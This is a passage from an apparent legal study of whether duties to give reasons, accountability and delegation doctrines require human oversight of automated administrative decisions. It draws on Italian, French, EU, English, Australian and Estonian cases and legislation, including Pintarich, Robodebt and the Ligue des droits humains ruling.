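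The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, did not go so far. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, it accepted full automation for standardised procedures that involve objectively verifiable data and no discretion. But it required the rule inside the software to be knowable, meaning that citizens can understand it and judges can review it fully. The teachers won because it was impossible to understand how the ministry had allocated the posts, and the court considered this a defect in itself.

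Judgment 8472 of December 2019 dealt with the same recruitment plan and set out three principles. The first, knowability, gives citizens affected by an algorithm a right to "decipher its logic", which Galetta and D'Ancona trace to the statutory duty to give reasons. The second, non-exclusivity, means that nobody has to accept a decision with significant effects that comes from an automated process alone, so an official must be able to check the output and validate or refute it. The third is that algorithms must not discriminate.

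The second view depends on how knowability and non-exclusivity relate, and the judgments do not derive one from the other. As De Bellis also notes, the Council of State based non-exclusivity on a written rule, Article 22 of the GDPR. Had the court thought that a duty to explain already entails human control, it could have stopped at knowability. Judgment 2270 also contains evidence against the view. The court wrote there that the judge may have to be the first to assess "on a 'human' level" what the software has assessed, which could not happen if an official had to review every output.

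Galetta and D'Ancona connect the duty to explain with human oversight when they discuss the similar rule in Italy's procurement code. They suggest that each authority needs a person in charge of the algorithm who can explain it to bidders, and that an official who can explain a decision can reasonably confirm or reject it. This seems right about the official's ability, since someone who understands why the program ranked a bidder third is well placed to notice that it misread a price. But the duty to explain does not oblige this person to check the ranking before the bidder complains. Italy's 2025 law has since expressly required human control of AI, so whether the duty to explain implies such control now matters mainly for ordinary rule-based software.

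### Systems that change their own rules

The clearest judicial support for this derivation concerns software that learns from data and adjusts itself. In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council reviewed a data protection law that let public authorities base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. Decision 2018-765 DC upheld the law, subject to conditions. Each individual decision must mention the algorithm, the authority must disclose the algorithm's main characteristics on request, and if secrecy prevents this, the authority may not decide by algorithm alone. The law also required the body responsible for the processing to keep control of the algorithm and its development, so that it could explain to each person, in detail and in intelligible form, how the algorithm worked in that person's case. The Council concluded that an authority may not rely exclusively on algorithms that can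 revise their own rules without that body's control and validation.

This paragraph of the judgment contains nearly the whole argument that control is mandatory because explanation is mandatory. But the Council did not have to derive the duty of control from the duty to explain, because the statute already contained it. It did derive the exclusion of self-revising systems from the duty to explain. The duty of control also falls on the responsible body and concerns the system, and the same judgment allows that body to refuse an application that no official has read.

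The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result for airline passengers in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022). Under a 2016 directive, special police units compare booking data with databases and with criteria set in advance, looking for signs of terrorism or serious crime. An officer must review every match individually. In 2018 and 2019, officers found on review that at least five out of six of the people the systems had singled out were wrong matches. The Court held that "pre-determined" criteria exclude self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weight without human intervention. It added that with such systems an officer may be unable to find out why the program produced a match, which could make the individual review pointless and deprive passengers of an effective remedy in court.

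Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, read this passage narrowly. They consider it arguably a side remark about final decisions by AI tools, and they think it excludes only technology that leaves a reviewer without enough information, not machine learning as such. Their point about information is persuasive, because both of the Court's added reasons concern opacity. Their point about final decisions fits the case less well, since a match under the directive is never a final decision. More importantly here, the directive already required an officer to review each match, and the Court inferred that the software must be intelligible enough for this review to work. The view that a duty to explain implies human oversight needs the opposite inference, from intelligible software to an officer. The Court's point about effective remedies comes closer to supporting this view,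 because it rests on a general right and not on the directive, but it leads to a ban on opaque systems and leaves open who must operate the transparent ones.

### Recent law on what an explanation must contain

Since 2024, EU and Spanish law have made the duty to explain more demanding. The most useful ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025). An Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and she asked the credit agency how it had assessed her. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data to reach its result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.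 An agency that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs her interests against the agency's.

The ruling supersedes the reading of Galetta and Hofmann, who in 2023 still understood the same provision as concerned mainly with how a system works in general, not with individual decisions. It also strengthens the claim that giving reasons requires reconstructing how the decision was made, since the agency must explain what it "actually" did. But it weakens the claim that people must do this reconstruction. A program can work out by itself that a higher income would have led to a better score, by rerunning the calculation with other figures.

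Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. To describe that role, an official must know what the system did and what the office did with it, so this is perhaps the transparency rule that comes closest to assuming that a person is involved. The right has the same gaps as the Act's list of high-risk uses. De Bellis concludes that it would not help the taxpayer accused of fraud, because the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud. However, that exemption belongs to the entry on credit scoring. A different entry covers programs that decide whether to withdraw an essential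 benefit, so the exemption would not necessarily remove them.

In Spain, a non-profit organisation called Civio asked the government for the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills known as the social bonus. Civio suspected that the program was rejecting people who were entitled to the discount. The authorities and two lower courts refused the request, citing intellectual property and security, but the Supreme Court ruled in Civio's favour on 11 September 2025. With a rule-based program such as BOSCO, outsiders can use the code to find exactly where the software departs from the law, even if nobody in the ministry has noticed the error. The judgment therefore supports the public's ability to reconstruct outcomes, whether or not any official can do so.

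Code is far less useful for other kinds of software. Galetta and Hofmann point out that a large language model's source code reveals little about how the system reached a particular result. France's administrative code has given people a right to information about algorithms since 2016, but Galetta and Hofmann are unimpressed by early experience there, because the details of a system may not help someone understand the decision in their own case.

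### One person for each case, or a few who know the system

Even if all the premises hold, they show only that officials must understand the system, and one well-informed team may meet that requirement for a million decisions. Ferrari Zumbini accepts this for Britain, where she thinks fairness requires some oversight of significant decisions but not an employee to check each one. Sampling, quality control and a human appeal may be enough. Her formula for the Netherlands is also compatible with this approach, since it allows the algorithm to decide as long as officials can explain what it did.

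A small team can explain many decisions made by a rule-based program. Suppose that a bonus requires a fall in turnover of at least a third. The staff who build the platform can attach a sentence to that condition, and the program can fill in the applicant's figures, as in "Your turnover fell by 28%, and the scheme requires 33.3%." That sentence gives the true reason for the refusal, and thousands of applicants can each receive one without any official reading their forms. People who understand the rules are needed only once, to write and test the sentences.

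Supporters of the second view have two replies. One is that the duty to give reasons concerns the individual decision, and knowing how the system works cannot replace knowing how it handled this person's information. Galetta and Hofmann insist on this difference and want authorities to state in every decision that they used an automated tool, which tool it was and which databases it drew on. But the program can print these details as easily as the turnover figure. The other, stronger reply is that if the applicant has sent in an argument, the reasons should address it, and nobody can write a response in advance to an argument that nobody foresaw. Here the duty to explain does imply human involvement in the individual case, at least as long as the software cannot answer such arguments.

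Programs that learn from data are harder to explain because they have no list of conditions to which anyone could attach explanatory sentences. Ferrari Zumbini describes reasoning in reverse, where the software produces a result and the authority and the court then look for grounds to justify it. She suggests that authorities should also monitor overall outcomes, citing the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where the disproportionate effect on foreigners became visible only across many cases. Such monitoring requires people, but it would not reveal why Ms Tramp in particular may not sell newspapers. If nobody at the authority can find that out, the duty to explain implies that the authority should not have used the kiosk program for such decisions at all, or should have had an official decide on independent grounds, rather than that an official should be in charge of the program.

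The number of officials an authority needs also depends on when it must have its reasons ready. English law, and to some extent American law, lets an authority add reasons once the case is in court, so an authority there could manage with a few specialists who reconstruct only the decisions that people challenge. According to Ferrari Zumbini, an Italian court would disregard such late reasons and annul the decision. An Italian authority must therefore be able to explain every refusal when sending it, which in practice requires either simple software or many informed officials.

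### Reasons written by software

Programs that write the reasons themselves pose the strongest challenge to the factual premise. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, discusses Nevada's plan to use a Google AI service in unemployment benefit appeals. The service analyses the hearing transcript and the documents, recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, and supplies its analysis. A human referee then signs or revises the ruling. The state expected the time per ruling to fall from three hours to five minutes.

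Galetta and Hofmann object to having one program decide and another reconstruct a possible reason from the outcome. Because the second program has learned which considerations the law accepts, it will produce acceptable reasons, which may differ from the factors that determined the first program's decision. For example, a refusal that resulted from the applicant's postcode could be explained by public demand. If the duty is to state the true grounds, the authority has breached it, and a more convincing explanation makes the breach harder to discover.

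Judges review an official's stated reasons, even though the official may have refused an application on a hunch and then found a provision that fits. A defender of machine-written reasons can argue that the law should not demand more of a program. The comparison is fair to a degree, but an official who writes reasons has at least a chance to notice that they do not hold and to change the decision, and a court or superior can question the official about them. A separate program that has to justify a fixed outcome has no such chance, and it would probably have justified the opposite outcome just as fluently.

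This can be tested, which offers a way to resolve the dispute. If the reason given for rejecting an applicant is low turnover, the authority can raise the turnover figure, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the outcome changes. Reasons that reliably pass such tests are tied to the decision, whether a person or a machine wrote them. The rule-based bonus platform's reasons would pass by design. For a learning system, somebody has to design the tests, decide how many failures are tolerable and withdraw the system if it fails too often. Machine-written reasons therefore reduce the need for people to write or read individual decisions, but people who understand the system are still needed.

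Pasquale would not accept even accurate reasons if no person had thought them through. He argues that legal reasons should reflect real engagement with the case, and that a language model merely predicts the next word and has no experience of what a refusal does to someone's life. He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as a fishing licence or a red-light camera fine, provided that people can appeal to a human without much delay. The point about predicting words carries little weight here, because how a model produces its text does not by itself show that the reasons are bad. The point about engagement is more serious, but it relies on a different duty. Pasquale's main legal authority is *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case in which a minister had to "consider" representations about a sacred site and relied on a summary instead. The judges held that the minister had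 to apply his own mind to the material. They were interpreting a statutory duty to consider, which presupposes somebody who considers. A duty to explain does not presuppose this to the same extent. For American law, where courts require a "satisfactory explanation", Pasquale has to rest the point on the word "articulate", which seems a weak basis for requiring human thought.

### What the duty to explain gives Mrs Ratatouille

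The bonus refusal is unlawful under almost any version of the duty to give reasons, and Ferrari Zumbini reports that nearly all the legal systems in the study would regard the bare message as a defect. The case also illustrates the factual premise. When Mrs Ratatouille asked for an explanation, the office staff could tell her what the blocking meant legally but not why it had happened, perhaps because nobody there knew. An authority in that position cannot perform its duty until it finds or trains someone who can read the platform's rules.

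The authority could comply without letting that person decide her case, by changing the platform to state which condition she failed and what figure it used. If the platform is rule-based, as it appears to be, this would take little programming, and the next refusal would be properly reasoned and still fully automated. If a learning system had rejected her because her application resembled earlier fraudulent ones, the authority would have much more to do. It would have to establish what the resemblance was and whether the law allows it to count, and an official would almost certainly have to open her file to do so.

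A proper reason would help her a lot in either case. If she had typed one digit too many, she would notice the mistake as soon as she read "your turnover rose by 840%". But the platform does not let her correct or resubmit the form, and a duty to explain the refusal does not oblige anyone to reopen it. To have it reopened, she has to rely on her right to a hearing or on an appeal.

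## The view that accountability already implies human oversight

Another argument for an implied requirement of human oversight concerns who makes the decision. If the kiosk program could print a full and accurate account of why it advised against Ms Tramp, she could no longer complain about missing reasons, but she could still ask who had refused her the licence. A statute gives the power to decide to a particular office, such as a minister, a tax commissioner or a local licensing authority. The legislature chose that office, perhaps for its expertise or because voters can hold it to account, so the office has to use the power itself. If the power involves discretion, using it includes thinking about the case. The office also has to answer for the result. An official who simply adopts a program's output has not thought about the case, and on this argument the decision is unlawful even if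 the output was sensible.

The argument rests mainly on common law doctrines that judges developed long before computers, in disputes about ministers and boards that had let somebody else decide. In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) set out how English courts could use several of these doctrines against officials who rely too heavily on software, but note that the courts had not yet done so. Most claims about how the doctrines apply to automation are therefore predictions.

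### Delegation to a machine

An office may not pass its statutory power to someone else unless the law allows it. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to British government lawyers, Lord Sales (2025) explains that an office that passes on its power may also shed its responsibility. Sales sits on the UK Supreme Court, so the lecture gives some idea of how a senior judge might approach automation, though it is not legally binding.

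English law has a large exception for government departments. Under the *Carltona* doctrine, named after a 1943 case, officials may exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name, since no minister could decide thousands of cases personally. The minister still answers to Parliament for what they do. Sales warns against assuming that the doctrine covers software as it covers officials. He thinks every authority should first ask whether it has the legal power to make decisions by software at all. He sees little difficulty if software merely helps an official who actively decides, but the question becomes serious if nobody takes part in individual cases, even if somebody supervises the system as a whole.

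One objection is that a program is a tool, not a delegate. A tax office that works out a bill on a calculator has delegated nothing. This seems right for the bonus platform if it is rule-based, because the authority has already set the condition and the software only compares two figures. It is less convincing for the kiosk program, which may weigh traffic against an applicant's finances in a way that nobody at the authority chose. Software acts more like a delegate when more of the choice is left to it.

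A legislature can remove the objection by authorising decisions by computer, as the British and Canadian legislatures have done for some social security and immigration decisions. Daly points out in *Accountable Automated Decision-making* that such a provision solves only the problem of delegation, and the authority must still comply with the rest of administrative law. Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example. Huggins explains in *Addressing Disconnection* that a statute expressly allowed computers to make social security decisions. From 2016 the government used software to claim back benefits, and the software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, although the law required the actual income for each fortnight. The statute's permission to use computers did not make this calculation lawful, and a royal commission later found the scheme unlawful.

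### Fettered discretion and relevant considerations

An office with discretion may adopt a general policy, but it "fetters" its discretion if it applies the policy so rigidly that it will not listen to anyone with an unusual case. In the leading case, *British Oxygen*, the government's policy was to refuse investment grants for items that cost less than £25, which excluded the company's gas cylinders. The House of Lords accepted the policy because the minister had remained willing to hear arguments against applying it. Software can easily fail this test because a typical administrative program applies one model to every applicant and cannot make exceptions. Sales concludes that if a statute grants discretion, an automated system may be unlawful when the office that holds the power does not oversee it at all. Authorities might then have to limit AI to supporting tasks, such as flagging files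 for an official to examine.

An office also fails to use its discretion if it lets someone else dictate the answer. In *Lavender* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. An official who treats a program's opinion as final is in much the same position as the housing minister. Sales thinks relying on such an opinion could be lawful if the official can show real oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. He derives these conditions from the common law, but they are close to the ones that European data protection authorities set for human involvement under the GDPR.

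It is less clear whether the bar on fettering requires a person in every discretionary decision. Sales himself notes that courts have come to value the consistent application of policy, which software does well. An authority could let a program handle ordinary applications and have an official read any letter explaining why a case is different. That would arguably satisfy *British Oxygen*, which requires the authority to be willing to listen but not to reconsider its policy for applicants who raise nothing unusual. If the software itself can read the letter and change the outcome, the objection that software is too rigid weakens further, and the case for requiring a person has to rest on the objection about delegation.

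The duty to take account of relevant considerations raises a similar difficulty. An office must consider whatever the statute expressly or implicitly makes relevant and disregard what is irrelevant. Kazim and Tomlinson describe how software can lead an official to breach this duty. If a design error leaves a relevant factor out of a risk score, an official who relies on the score leaves it out too. The official may also use an output for a purpose it was not meant for, for instance by treating a score that predicts late payment as evidence that someone is unfit to run a kiosk.

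Sales would have courts check whether the official considered several things about the software:

- whether the inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision;
- how accurate the system has been in actual use;
- how much weight to give to matters outside the model;
- how uncertain the causal link is between the inputs and the prediction.

A licensing clerk could hardly answer these questions without help from someone who knows the system well. But the basic duty is only to take the right factors into account, and a program can be written to include or omit factors. Sales suggests that whether software can meet this duty may depend on why Parliament listed the factors. Software may pose no particular problem if Parliament wanted consistent outcomes, but a person may have to weigh the factors if it had fairness or dignity in mind. He thinks Parliament should settle this itself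 but doubts that it will find the time.

### The duty to inquire

An office must also find out enough to make a rational decision. This duty is named after *Tameside*, a 1976 case in which a newly elected council wanted to keep the grammar schools its predecessor had agreed to replace with comprehensives. The education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and he ordered it to carry out the old plan. Lord Diplock considered whether the secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The order was unlawful because the secretary had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

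Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, applies this duty to officials who act on AI recommendations. He begins with a gap in British data protection law. In 2021, Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, could still conclude that a public authority needed a specific legal basis to rely wholly on automation. Since 5 February 2026, a new Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required safeguards, including a right to human intervention, for significant decisions based solely on automated processing. These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. Huq argues that in such cases the official must inquire into whether the AI system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. How far the official must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily the official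 relies on the system.

The standard for breach is lenient towards authorities. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute about where to rebury Richard III, the court held that an authority may largely decide for itself how much to investigate. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review if AI endangers fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq would keep the existing standard, but argues that the more an authority relies on a system's recommendation, the more central the system's reliability becomes to a rational decision. A court could adopt his approach without changing the law, but a claimant would still have to show irrationality, and an authority that had read the supplier's accuracy figures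 might well meet the standard.

A Canadian case suggests what the duty could achieve. In *Barre* (2022), which Daly discusses, a decision-maker took away two women's refugee status after the government produced photo comparisons suggesting they were Kenyan students, not Somali refugees. The women replied that the comparisons probably came from facial recognition software, which is notoriously unreliable for Black women. The Federal Court quashed the decision, mainly because the decision-maker had given inadequate reasons for refusing to look into this.

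In *Tameside* and *Barre*, however, a person was already making the decision and had not asked enough questions. The duty governs how an official uses software, but does not clearly require an authority to involve an official. An authority might also make most of the necessary inquiries once, before it installs the system, and repeat them only when the software or the applicants change.

### Whether a decision requires a mental process

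The Australian case *Pintarich* most literally supports the view that a person must exercise statutory powers. In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. An officer, Mr Celantano, spoke to Pintarich and understood that Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest. Celantano typed some details into a template, and the system generated and sent a letter he never read. The letter said the office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, including interest. This was about $318,000 less than Pintarich owed. Pintarich borrowed from his bank, which had seen the letter, and paid on time. The office later said it had sent the letter by mistake, and in May 2016 it waived only part of the interest.

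Pintarich argued that the letter had already waived the interest and that the office could not decide the matter again. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges read the letter as he did, but two of them dismissed his appeal. As Huggins explains, the majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. The letter was therefore not a decision. The High Court refused permission for a further appeal.

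Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process but thought this was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since agencies already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano was doing his job, had authority to waive the interest and had caused the letter to go out. If he had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typist's error, the tax office could not have disowned it, and Kerr saw no reason to treat a template differently. The majority thought such situations would seldom arise, but Kerr was sceptical because officials now work so closely with software.

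In *Pintarich*, the majority's test helped the authority, although it seems to favour people who want human oversight. It allowed the tax office to disown its own letter because nobody there had thought about it. The test could also harm people whose applications a machine refuses. Australia's main statute on judicial review applies to "decisions", so a refusal that no person has considered might escape review under it. Huggins, following other Australian scholars, calls this a "perverse incentive" to automate fully. Under this test, the refusal of Mrs Ratatouille's bonus might not count as a decision. She could then ask a court to order the authority to decide her application, but not to set the refusal aside.

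The majority's test combines two questions that would be better separated. A court can treat the output as a decision so that the person affected can challenge it, and then ask whether the office exercised its power as the statute requires. Kerr's dissent leaves room for this, because he distinguished a valid decision from a "purported" one, which has practical effects until a court sets it aside. Justice Melissa Perry, another Federal Court judge, has suggested outside court that using a rule-based program for a discretionary decision without human oversight could amount to a failure to exercise the discretion. On that approach, Ms Tramp could challenge a machine's refusal because no person had thought about it. *Pintarich* is also a weak precedent for systems that authorities deliberately use to make decisions, because Celantano's template was supposed to confirm a payment arrangement and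 nobody had meant it to decide anything about the interest.

### Australian legislation since Robodebt

The Australian Parliament has since shown that a statute can override the requirement of a mental process. In 2026 it passed a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, as the Australian Department of Health announced in *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026*. The department's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes the automation power as covering administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments. The proposal's wording was much broader. It allowed automation where a decision involved discretion, an evaluative judgement or "a state of mind being formed", according to Feedbagel's news summary *Australian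 bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*. The quoted phrase seems to be a response to *Pintarich*.

During the bill's passage, the government added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Edward Santow, a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner, and Sarah Sacher criticised the bill for having so few safeguards (Santow and Sacher, 2026). They wanted it to specify which decisions are safe to automate and to provide for effective oversight and review. They pointed to Robodebt, which affected half a million people and cost taxpayers about $2 billion to put right.

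In 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, which Australia still lacks. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has given the Attorney-General the task of developing one for federal agencies. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The government is unlikely to support her bill while it prepares its own safeguards.

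These events partly confirm the argument from statutory power, because a drafter who expressly permits a computer to form a state of mind presumably thinks the law would otherwise require a person to form it. The events also show that when courts infer this requirement from a statute's wording, the legislature can easily remove it by changing the wording, unless a constitution or a human rights treaty protects it.

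### Accountability in the GDPR

A related argument from European data protection law does not depend on how a particular statute allocates power. Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the "controller", the body that decides why and how to process personal data, responsible for complying with the regulation's principles and demonstrating that it complies. Those principles include lawfulness, fairness and accuracy. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, see this duty as the main reason why the GDPR requires human intervention. They understand accountability to require a person who takes control of the processing, accepts responsibility for it and can prove both through records and impact assessments.

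Lazcoz and de Hert find support in the history of Article 22. In 1992, while preparing the rule that preceded it, the European Commission warned that a decision-maker might attach too much weight to the seemingly objective output of sophisticated software and so abdicate responsibility. They recognise a second purpose, letting people influence and contest decisions about themselves. But they consider the controller's responsibility more important, because an individual right to human intervention helps only those who know about it and can use it.

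They consider transparency a poor basis for the requirement, and the structure of the GDPR supports this view. An organisation that adds a person to the process may no longer have to tell people about the automation. Human intervention can therefore leave people with less information, so informing them can hardly be its main purpose.

Article 5(2) alone does not require a person in each decision, though. It binds the controller, which in public administration is normally the authority as a whole, and an authority might demonstrate accuracy through tests and audits. Lazcoz and de Hert use Article 5(2) to interpret Article 22, which already requires human intervention in some cases, so they explain an existing rule more than they derive a new one. On their account, intervention is meaningful if the controller can demonstrate that the people involved contribute to lawful, fair and accurate processing.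 If an authority's records showed that its reviewers made decisions less accurate, accountability would be a reason to change their role or even remove them.

### Someone to decide or someone to blame

Legal systems generally agree that an automated decision belongs to the authority that issues it. Ferrari Zumbini finds that authorities are now also responsible for which system they choose, how it is designed and configured, and how they manage and monitor it, much as a manufacturer is responsible for a product. Dutch authorities, which buy many of their systems from outside developers, use standard contract clauses to keep final responsibility with the public body. In the United States, each federal agency has a Chief AI Officer who monitors how it uses AI and assesses the risks.

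This wider responsibility weakens the case for a person in every decision. A car manufacturer is liable for a defective brake even if no employee inspected that brake, and this liability gives it a reason to test brakes thoroughly. An authority can likewise answer for a wrongly refused bonus by paying the money, correcting the software and explaining to parliament how the error happened. As with the duty to explain, a small team that knows the system may be enough.

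Some rules do require a named individual, such as the Austrian requirement of a signature, which can be a mere formality. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the danger of such arrangements using the term "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which attention centred more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them. A benefits officer who has to sign several hundred computer-generated refusals a day could end up in the same position.

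The usual reply is that responsibility must come with control, and Lazcoz and de Hert build this into their definition of accountability. The principle rules out having someone sign a decision they cannot change. But an authority can comply either by giving the benefits officer the information, time and power to override the software, or by no longer blaming the officer and instead holding responsible the managers who chose the system and set its thresholds. Only the first approach involves a person in each individual decision. Italy's 2025 law makes the person who decides solely responsible for measures involving AI, which would be unfair to officials if authorities adopted neither approach.

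Accountability therefore does not require a person's judgement in each case. The grant of discretion is a stronger basis for that requirement. A statute that allows a minister to act "if satisfied" that something is fair requires a judgement about the particular case, and an authority cannot meet that requirement by showing that its software usually performs well. If the statute fixes the outcome, as it probably does for the restaurant bonus, the authority only has to reach the correct result, whether or not anyone looked at the file.

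### How far judicial review can stretch

Even where the doctrines apply, a claimant has to prove that an official failed to think, and the authority usually holds the evidence. English judicial review relies mainly on written statements, with little disclosure of documents and hardly any cross-examination. Sales would apply authorities' existing duty to be candid with the court about relevant facts before a claim begins, if the challenge concerns an automated decision. He would also have courts admit more expert evidence and extend the three-month time limit more readily, because someone may need longer than that to learn how an opaque system works. If there were signs of a systemic problem, the court could require the authority to explain the system's operation and outcomes beyond the claimant's case.

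Sales is more cautious about reviewing entire systems. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that a claimant challenging a policy must show that it will lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases, and that a risk of unfair decisions is not enough. Few applicants could prove this about a learning system. Sales also expects courts to look for remedies that do not force an authority to scrap an expensive system that generally works, such as giving the authority time to correct it. He concludes that judicial review can adapt but will not be a complete answer.

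Daly identifies a problem that better disclosure in a single case might not solve. Canada uses software to automatically approve the eligibility of simple applications for temporary residence visas, and sends the more complex ones to officers. Officers who see only complex applications may, over time, become more suspicious of all of them. The software would then influence refusals that officers appear to have made independently, and the papers before the court would not show that influence.

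### The doctrines applied to the kiosk licence

If Ms Tramp's case arose in England, she would probably begin with delegation. The Local Government Act 1972 allows a council to delegate decisions to a committee, an officer or another council, and a program is none of these. The council will reply that an officer signed the refusal and that the program only advised. *Lavender* helps her, because the housing minister had also issued the refusal himself and the court looked at who had really decided. A judge could reasonably infer from the bare wording of the refusal, much as Conticelli does, that the officer had treated the program's opinion as final. The council could rebut this with a note made at the time showing that the officer had considered her application and might have departed from the advice.

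Her other arguments depend more on what she can find out. If the program ignored something important about her street, or counted personal circumstances unrelated to selling newspapers, the refusal may rest on the wrong considerations. She could also argue that the council never asked whether the program gives reliable advice about kiosks. But the council has refused her access to the program, and under the lenient standard for inquiries it might only need to show that it had some sensible basis for trusting the program.

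The majority's test in *Pintarich* would give her little help. The officer presumably meant to refuse the licence, and that may be enough of a mental process even if the officer's only thought was to follow the program. If she wins on delegation or fettering, the court will normally quash the refusal and send the application back to the council. An officer will then have to consider the application properly, but may read the program's opinion again and agree with it after real thought.

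## The view that other safeguards can do the same work

An authority can often explain its decisions and answer for them without having an official read every file. Supporters of this view conclude that a legal system may protect applicants just as well by other means as by requiring a person to take part in each decision. Ferrari Zumbini comes close to this position for fully automated decisions. If no official takes part before the decision, she would have authorities strengthen other safeguards. Beforehand, they would make the code open, test the software rigorously and strictly limit what it may decide. Afterwards, they would make the result easy to contest and regularly review outcomes.

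### How an argument from functional equivalence works

Comparative lawyers call two legal arrangements functional equivalents if they solve the same problem by different means, an idea central to Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz's textbook *An Introduction to Comparative Law*. For example, German and English law both protect people who rashly promise gifts. In Germany, such a promise normally binds the giver only if a notary has recorded it. English law gives notaries no such role, but it enforces the promise only if the giver made it in a deed, a formal document signed in front of a witness. A German lawyer who looked only for notaries would wrongly conclude that English law offers no protection.

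The argument requires identifying the purpose of a rule, finding what serves that purpose in the other system, and showing that it does so equally well. The last step complicates the gift example, because a notary has to explain to the giver what the promise means, whereas the witness to a deed only watches someone sign. A deed is about as good as a notary for proving that the giver made the promise, but less good for warning the giver.

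The common error is to find some safeguard in the other system and assume it is equivalent. For example, one country requires an official to check refusals, and another requires authorities to keep logs. Because both rules relate to accountability, the logs are said to replace the official, but nobody has yet shown that they catch the mistakes the official would have caught. It is not enough that both countries value accountability, because a functional comparison, as della Cananea explains, is a search for shared features with a specific legal significance, not for general maxims.

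One of his two hypothetical cases shows how easily the error happens. A teacher called Caio ranks near the top in a recruitment competition, but an algorithm assigns him to a distant school he never asked for, while lower-ranked colleagues get their first choice. He asks the court for the source code, argues that the authority should have published its criteria, and complains that no person checked the assignment. The code might help him discover what went wrong, but having it would not change his assignment. Della Cananea counts Estonia among the most open systems because the code behind public decisions that use AI is available online. The Estonian report in the same study, Nyman-Metcalf's *Estonia* (2026), describes something narrower, a repository of basic AI components that anyone with an Estonian digital identity can reuse. Caio could study every component in it without learning how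 the ministry had configured the program that assigned him.

The purpose of oversight can also be defined so that it settles in advance whether other safeguards can serve it. Almost any safeguard serves a purpose as broad as "accountability", and only a person can serve one as narrow as "that a person looks at the file". The question is open for the purposes between these: finding faulty rules, catching mistakes in single files, fitting the decision to the person, explaining it, and assigning responsibility for it. It is less clear whether respect for dignity belongs on this list.

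### Estonia: responsibility for the settings

Estonia has no general rule on automated decisions. Its parliament authorises them in separate acts on subjects such as taxes, registers and unemployment insurance. According to Nyman-Metcalf, automated decisions carry the same procedural guarantees as other decisions, because Estonian lawyers see software as one more tool of the authority. In a 2023 case about school places, the Tallinn Administrative Court reasoned that somebody orders the software and sets its parameters. If the parameters are wrong or unlawful, the result will be wrong too, and the authority has to answer for it.

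Ferrari Zumbini adds that human intervention becomes mandatory in Estonia whenever the algorithm cannot safeguard values such as privacy, security or the correctness of the decision, and calls this a kind of emergency brake. The Estonian report says only that human intervention "may be needed" in such cases. The difference matters because intervention that only may be required is a poor substitute for a compulsory check.

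Estonia's Supreme Court gave better support for the stronger version in its Päraküla case, which Ivo Pilving, a judge of that court, summarises in lecture slides (Pilving, in *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law*). The Environmental Board used an automated "expert system" to issue tens of thousands of felling permits a year, some within seconds of the application. The disputed permits covered forest in a "green network", an area that the local plan set aside to connect natural habitats. The municipality had not specified how to protect it, so the Board had broad discretion, but nobody had programmed the system to consider the special requirements of such areas. The court declared the permits unlawful. It accepted that authorities may automate standard discretionary decisions, but held that a human official must decide complex or atypical ones.

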